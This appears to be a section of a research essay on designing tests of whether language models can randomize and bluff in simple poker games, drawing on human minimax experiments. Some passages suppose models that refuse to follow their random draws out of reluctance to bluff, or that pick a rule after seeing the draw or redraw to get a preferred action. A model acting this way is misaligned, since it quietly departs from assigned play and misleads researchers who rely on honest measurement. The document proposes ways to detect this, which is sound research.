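People are also poor at randomizing in their heads, which raises the question of whether a test should require it of a model. In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) had pairs of people play a simple game repeatedly. In two-person zero-sum games, minimax play, which limits the most that an opponent can gain, is the same as equilibrium play. On average, players made each move at almost exactly the rate minimax theory predicted, but individuals differed from one another more than the theory predicted.

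In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the same data and found less support for the theory. Players' choices were strongly serially correlated, and several players responded to their opponents' past moves. The players came no closer to equilibrium as they gained experience. Their average was close to the right rate even though individual players were predictable, much as Foster's pooled rates obscured the fact that some models always picked the first action in the list.

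Rapoport, Erev and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, tested thirty pairs of people on three small poker games in which only one player had private information. The informed players bluffed less often than they would in equilibrium, and the uninformed players called more often. Bluffing less is the best response to someone who calls too much, so the shortage of bluffs alone doesn't show that people failed to randomize.

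Professional athletes do better in their own sports. A goalkeeper who can predict where a penalty kick will go has a good chance of saving it, so kickers have to vary their direction unpredictably. If a kicker scored more often on one side, he would gain by kicking there more often, so in equilibrium the success rates should be equal. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found equal success rates and serially independent choices in professional football. Earlier work on first serves in tennis also supported the theory. But *Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of about half a million serves, found that players changed direction too often for their choices to be independent. The rates at which women won points fitted the theory less well than the men's, but still much better than the results of O'Neill's subjects.

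It is unclear whether this skill carries over to other games, a dispute that Van Essen and Wooders (2013) review in *Blind Stealing*. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that Spanish footballers in a laboratory played O'Neill's game almost exactly as the theory predicts. Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce this with American footballers or professional poker players. Wooders then re-examined the data on the Spanish footballers and found that their rates were too close to the expected ones, as if they had been filling quotas like those of Gemma and Qwen.

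Van Essen and Wooders ran an experiment with 34 people with online poker experience and 42 without. The deck held one ace and three kings, and each player got one card. The first player could bet or fold, and the second could then call or fold. In equilibrium, the first player always bets the ace and bluffs with a king half the time, and the second player calls with a king three quarters of the time. Pairs of players from the same group played up to 200 hands.

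Both groups bet too often, but the experienced players came closer to equilibrium and called at the right rate overall. Most of the difference was there from the beginning. The novices then moved closer, and in the second half of the experiment the researchers could no longer reject the hypothesis that both groups mixed at the same rates. Individuals in both groups still varied more than equilibrium allows.

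When unaided play fails, people look for outside help, as poker players do with watches and card suits. In Yang's horse-racing game, a human player kept losing with fixed plans, then used prime numbers to choose horses and began to break even. Foster cites an experiment in which 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. A comparison between people and models should therefore give a randomizer to both or neither. Without one, the test would measure a skill that experienced players often avoid relying on.

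### Four versions of the same game

A test with four arms (versions of an experiment that differ in a planned way) can show how much of a poor result comes from implementation. The example here is the one-bet game with a pot-sized bet. The bettor should bluff with half of the worthless hands. This strategy earns 0.75 chips per deal against a caller who knows it and responds optimally.

In the unaided arm, the model plays with no tool. In the offered arm, it can choose whether to ask for a random number. In the stated-rate arm, the model gives a percentage for each action and the harness draws the action using those percentages. In the supplied-rate arm, the prompt gives the equilibrium probabilities and the model has a randomizer to carry them out.

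The table shows possible results for one imaginary model.

| Arm | Who chooses the rate | Source of randomness | Bluffing rate | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Model | Model's own sampling | 0 | 0.50 |
| Offered | Model | Randomizer, if the model asks | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Stated-rate | Model | Harness | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Supplied-rate | Researcher | Randomizer | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The unaided model falls 0.25 chips short of equilibrium. If the harness draws for it at its stated rate of 0.4, it earns 0.20 more, so 0.20 of the loss comes from implementation. The other 0.05 comes from selection, because the model chose 0.4 instead of 0.5. In general, if E(b) is what the bettor earns at a bluffing rate of b,

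implementation loss = E(stated rate) − E(unaided rate)  
selection loss = E(equilibrium rate) − E(stated rate)

The offered arm shows how much of the implementation loss the model can avoid by itself. Here it asks for a number with half of its worthless hands, bluffs when the number is below 0.4, and checks the other half without asking. That gives a bluffing rate of 0.2 and recovers 0.10 of the 0.20 chips lost. The harness log would show that the remaining 0.10 is lost on hands where the model never asked for a number.

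In the supplied-rate arm, the model is given the strategy and a randomizer, so it should earn 0.75. Suppose it bluffs only 30% of the time and earns 0.65. According to the log, the model might have drawn a number on every hand but checked in two out of five cases where its draw meant it should bluff. Neither poor randomizing nor a wrong rate can explain those checks. If the same model follows its draws when choosing between meaningless letters, reluctance to bluff is a likely explanation. Foster recommends the same combination of stated probabilities and a randomizer to anyone who delegates a decision and already knows the right mix.

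The two losses can have opposite signs and partly cancel. A model might state a bluffing rate of 20%, which would earn 0.60, but bluff 40% of the time when it plays unaided, which earns 0.70. Its selection loss is then 0.15 and its implementation loss is −0.10, for a total loss of only 0.05. Judged by total earnings, the model looks close to optimal, even though it chose a poor rate and then failed to follow it.

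The same calculation works in Kuhn poker. Suppose a model in the second seat states a rate of one quarter for bluffing with the jack after a check but never does so, and otherwise plays correctly. Against a best response, it loses 1/18 of a chip per hand without supplied randomness. It would win 1/36 if it bluffed at its stated rate, and 1/18 at the equilibrium rate. Failing to follow the stated rate (implementation) therefore accounts for 1/12 of a chip of the shortfall, and choosing the wrong rate (selection) accounts for the other 1/36.

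The model should write down its rule before it sees the random number. Otherwise it could pick whichever rule gives the action it prefers. At a stated probability of one half, a model can choose the named letter when the number is low or when it is high. Foster's Gemma chose it on high numbers in 201 of 480 such decisions. Its overall rate of choosing the named letter was still 48.5%, so it was probably not picking rules to suit itself, but a model reluctant to bluff might do so. The rule should also appear in the model's visible reply, because a rule stated only in its reasoning may be lost. The software that ran Gemma and Nemotron removed their earlier reasoning after a draw, so they could see the number but not the reasoning that had led them to ask for it.

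The harness should allow only one draw per decision, because a model with several could keep drawing until it got a particular result. Foster allowed four, but only Qwen and Nemotron took a second, in 30 and 17 valid decisions respectively.

### Whether the stated rate is the intended rate

The split assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model was trying to bluff 40% of the time when it played unaided. Asking the model for a percentage suggests that a mixture makes sense, and is a stronger hint than offering it a tool. A model that had never considered bluffing might first think of it when asked for a rate. Its unaided score of 0.50 would then reflect a wrong strategy, and the researcher would be wrong to attribute 0.20 of the loss to implementation.

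The earnings of 0.70 in the stated-rate arm do not depend on this assumption, because the harness draws from the percentage the model gives. That percentage is the model's actual move there and affects its score. Only the explanation of the gap between 0.50 and 0.70 is in doubt.

*Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002) used a related approach with people. It elicited the mixed strategies that players intended in O'Neill's game, so that poor randomizing would not be confused with a poor choice of strategy. The intended strategies were not the equilibrium ones either, so better randomizing alone would not have brought these players to equilibrium.

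The offered arm and the reasoning in the unaided arm can both help to check the assumption for a particular model. In the offered arm, a model that asks for a number and bluffs when it is below 0.4 has revealed a bluffing rate without being asked for one. If it names about the same rate in the stated-rate arm, that percentage probably reflects its own strategy. In the sample of unaided replies that Foster read, every Gemma and Qwen reply worked out an equilibrium mix without being asked to, so it is at least plausible that those models failed to carry out the mix. That explanation has less support for a model that never mentions bluffing in the unaided arm.

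The researcher can also change the bet size, because the right bluffing rate is higher for larger bets. A model that repeats a familiar figure from writing about poker will give the same rate for every bet size, while one that calculates should give rates that rise with the bet, even if they are not exactly right.

The instructions should make clear that 0% and 100% are acceptable answers, so that the request for a percentage does not push the model towards the middle.

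A model's actions can still differ from its written reasoning. Dai and colleagues had a judge model score how well actions matched the reasoning before them, on a scale from 0 to 2. In two poker games, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.85 and 1.88, while the small Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 and 1.60. These averages, from only 20 samples of reasoning per model, suggest that stronger models are more consistent, but they do not guarantee that a stated percentage guided the play.

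### Wording, order and temperature

A model that is reluctant to deceive may bluff less when the prompt uses words such as "lie" or "bluff". Replacing the action names with letters removes those words but may make the game harder to recognize. Van Essen and Wooders used poker terms because earlier research suggested that a familiar setting helps people apply what they know. They found that players who bet aggressively online did the same in the experiment, so familiar terms can bring out players' habits as well as their skills.

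Three wordings can help to separate these effects: ordinary poker terms, neutral letters, and terms that describe a bet with a worthless hand as deception. If the model bluffs at the same rate with poker terms and with letters but stops when the prompt mentions deception, the cause is probably unwillingness. If it does badly only with letters, it may have failed to connect the game with what it knows about poker. Comparing the wordings is especially informative in the supplied-rate arm, where the model doesn't need to know the right rate.

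The prompt also has to specify what the caller knows, because never bluffing is not a mistake against a caller who stays at equilibrium. In *Man Versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2013), people played against a computer that kept to its equilibrium mix, and only a minority played their own equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum game, a larger group played each action about equally often. If a test measures losses to an informed caller, the prompt should state that the caller is informed. This information might encourage mixing, but it would do so in every arm, so it would not by itself produce a difference between them.

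The harness should put each action first in the list equally often and keep the results for each order separate. If the researcher pools the results, a model that always chooses the first action will appear to earn 0.75, although a caller who knows the order can limit it to 0.50. The researcher should calculate the caller's best response for each order before averaging.

Temperature should be the same in every arm, above 0 so that an identical prompt can produce different replies, and low enough for the model to follow the instructions. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95% of the first replies were valid, which ruled out a temperature of 2 for Gemma's immediate answers and 1.25 for Nemotron's. Limits on reply length also matter, because if one arm loses many long replies, the remaining ones may overrepresent hands on which the model decided quickly. In Foster's randomizer condition,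 only 85.5% of Nemotron's early decisions were valid at the original limit, so Foster restarted the run with double the limit and a more tolerant rule for recognizing requests for a number.

### Measuring losses to an opponent

Small samples make even a perfect bluffer look exploitable. If a bettor bluffs with probability 50%, the observed rate over 100 worthless hands will differ from 50% by about four percentage points on average. A best response to the observed rate would appear to gain 0.02 chips per deal. This apparent gain comes entirely from chance and is 40% as large as the selection loss in the example above.

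Splitting the replies in half, as Foster does, avoids this bias. Against a perfect bluffer, calling and folding earn the same, so the caller's average gain on the second half is zero. The previous section's sample sizes still apply, because an unbiased estimate can be very imprecise. The stated-rate arm needs fewer hands, since the researcher can calculate earnings from the percentages without playing any deals.

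A fixed best response measures the largest possible loss, but real opponents have to learn. *Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game* (2009) describes an experiment in which 120 people played against a computer that used either the equilibrium strategy or fictitious play, an algorithm that learns to exploit poor play. A test for language models could use the same two opponents. A model that only gets its frequencies wrong should do worse against the learner than against the equilibrium player, whereas one that bets the wrong cards should lose to both.

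That experiment also used a game with an equilibrium that requires no randomizing. Each player draws from a small set of hands and can take a fixed action for each one. Such a game is a good control for the effect of offering a randomizer. A randomizer should not improve play there, so if a model bluffs better with one, the extra text or the chance to think again probably helped. If its results improve only in games that require randomizing, the random numbers are a more likely cause.

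Games with many private hands can also help show whether a model's problem is randomizing. Suppose the worthless hands in the one-bet game come in ten colours that the caller can't see. A model that bluffs with five of them and checks the rest can earn 0.75 without drawing any random numbers. If a model never bluffs when there is a single worthless hand but bluffs with about half of the ten colours, its problem is mainly with randomizing. If it bluffs with none of the ten either, the researcher should look at its strategy or its willingness to bluff. The researcher has to average over all ten colours to measure the bluffing rate correctly.

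### Kuhn poker as calibration

Softmax runs a poker competition, OS Poker, that already includes parts of this design. Its four games are Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, and two-player and six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player is a prompt. At each decision, the server sends the prompt, the player's private cards and the public state of the table to Anthropic's Claude, which chooses the action. The competition ranks players by the chips they win. Kuhn and Leduc are small enough to solve exactly, and Softmax also reports a player's exploitability in them as a calibration number.

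Measuring exploitability is a sensible use of Kuhn poker because it can reveal weaknesses that winnings miss. One of the two scripted opponents, "house", plays an exact Kuhn equilibrium. In the first seat it bets the jack one time in six and the king half the time. A prompt that never bluffs but makes no expected-value mistakes would break even against it over both seats. The other opponent, "rock", is deliberately easy to exploit and always acts the same way in the same situation, so the best strategy against it needn't be mixed either. Of these measures, only exploitability would expose the missing bluffs.

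The calculation needs the player's probability for every action at each of the 12 decision points, but Claude returns one action at a time. Softmax doesn't explain in its description how it gets the probabilities from these actions. If the software took a single reply at each point, every player would appear never to mix. A player in the second seat who never varies their action with the jack after a check or with the queen after a bet loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response, so even a perfect player would appear to lose at least that much instead of winning 1/18. With enough replies at each point the result becomes informative, but it still combines selection with implementation.

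Softmax mentions no randomizer for Claude, while the scripted equilibrium player draws its actions from exact probabilities. A competitor could write the right rates into a prompt and still see Claude check every jack. The competition could separate choosing the wrong rates from failing to follow the right ones by adding versions in which Claude states its probabilities and the server draws the action. Because the strategy is a prompt, a competitor could also tell Claude to generate its own random string and compare the results with those of an otherwise identical prompt.

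The competition controls well for luck in the cards by playing each shuffled deck twice with the players' positions switched, so each player gets the cards the other had. Every hand also begins with equal stacks, so a player's lead can't change the right strategy, as it could in the three-hand matches of Cheng and colleagues. But replaying the deck is safe only if the model doesn't see the earlier hand. In Kuhn poker, a player who remembers holding the jack the first time knows that the opponent has it the second time. A test that shows the model its history, for instance to check for alternation between bluffs and checks, would have to separate the two hands of each pair or give up the replayed deals.
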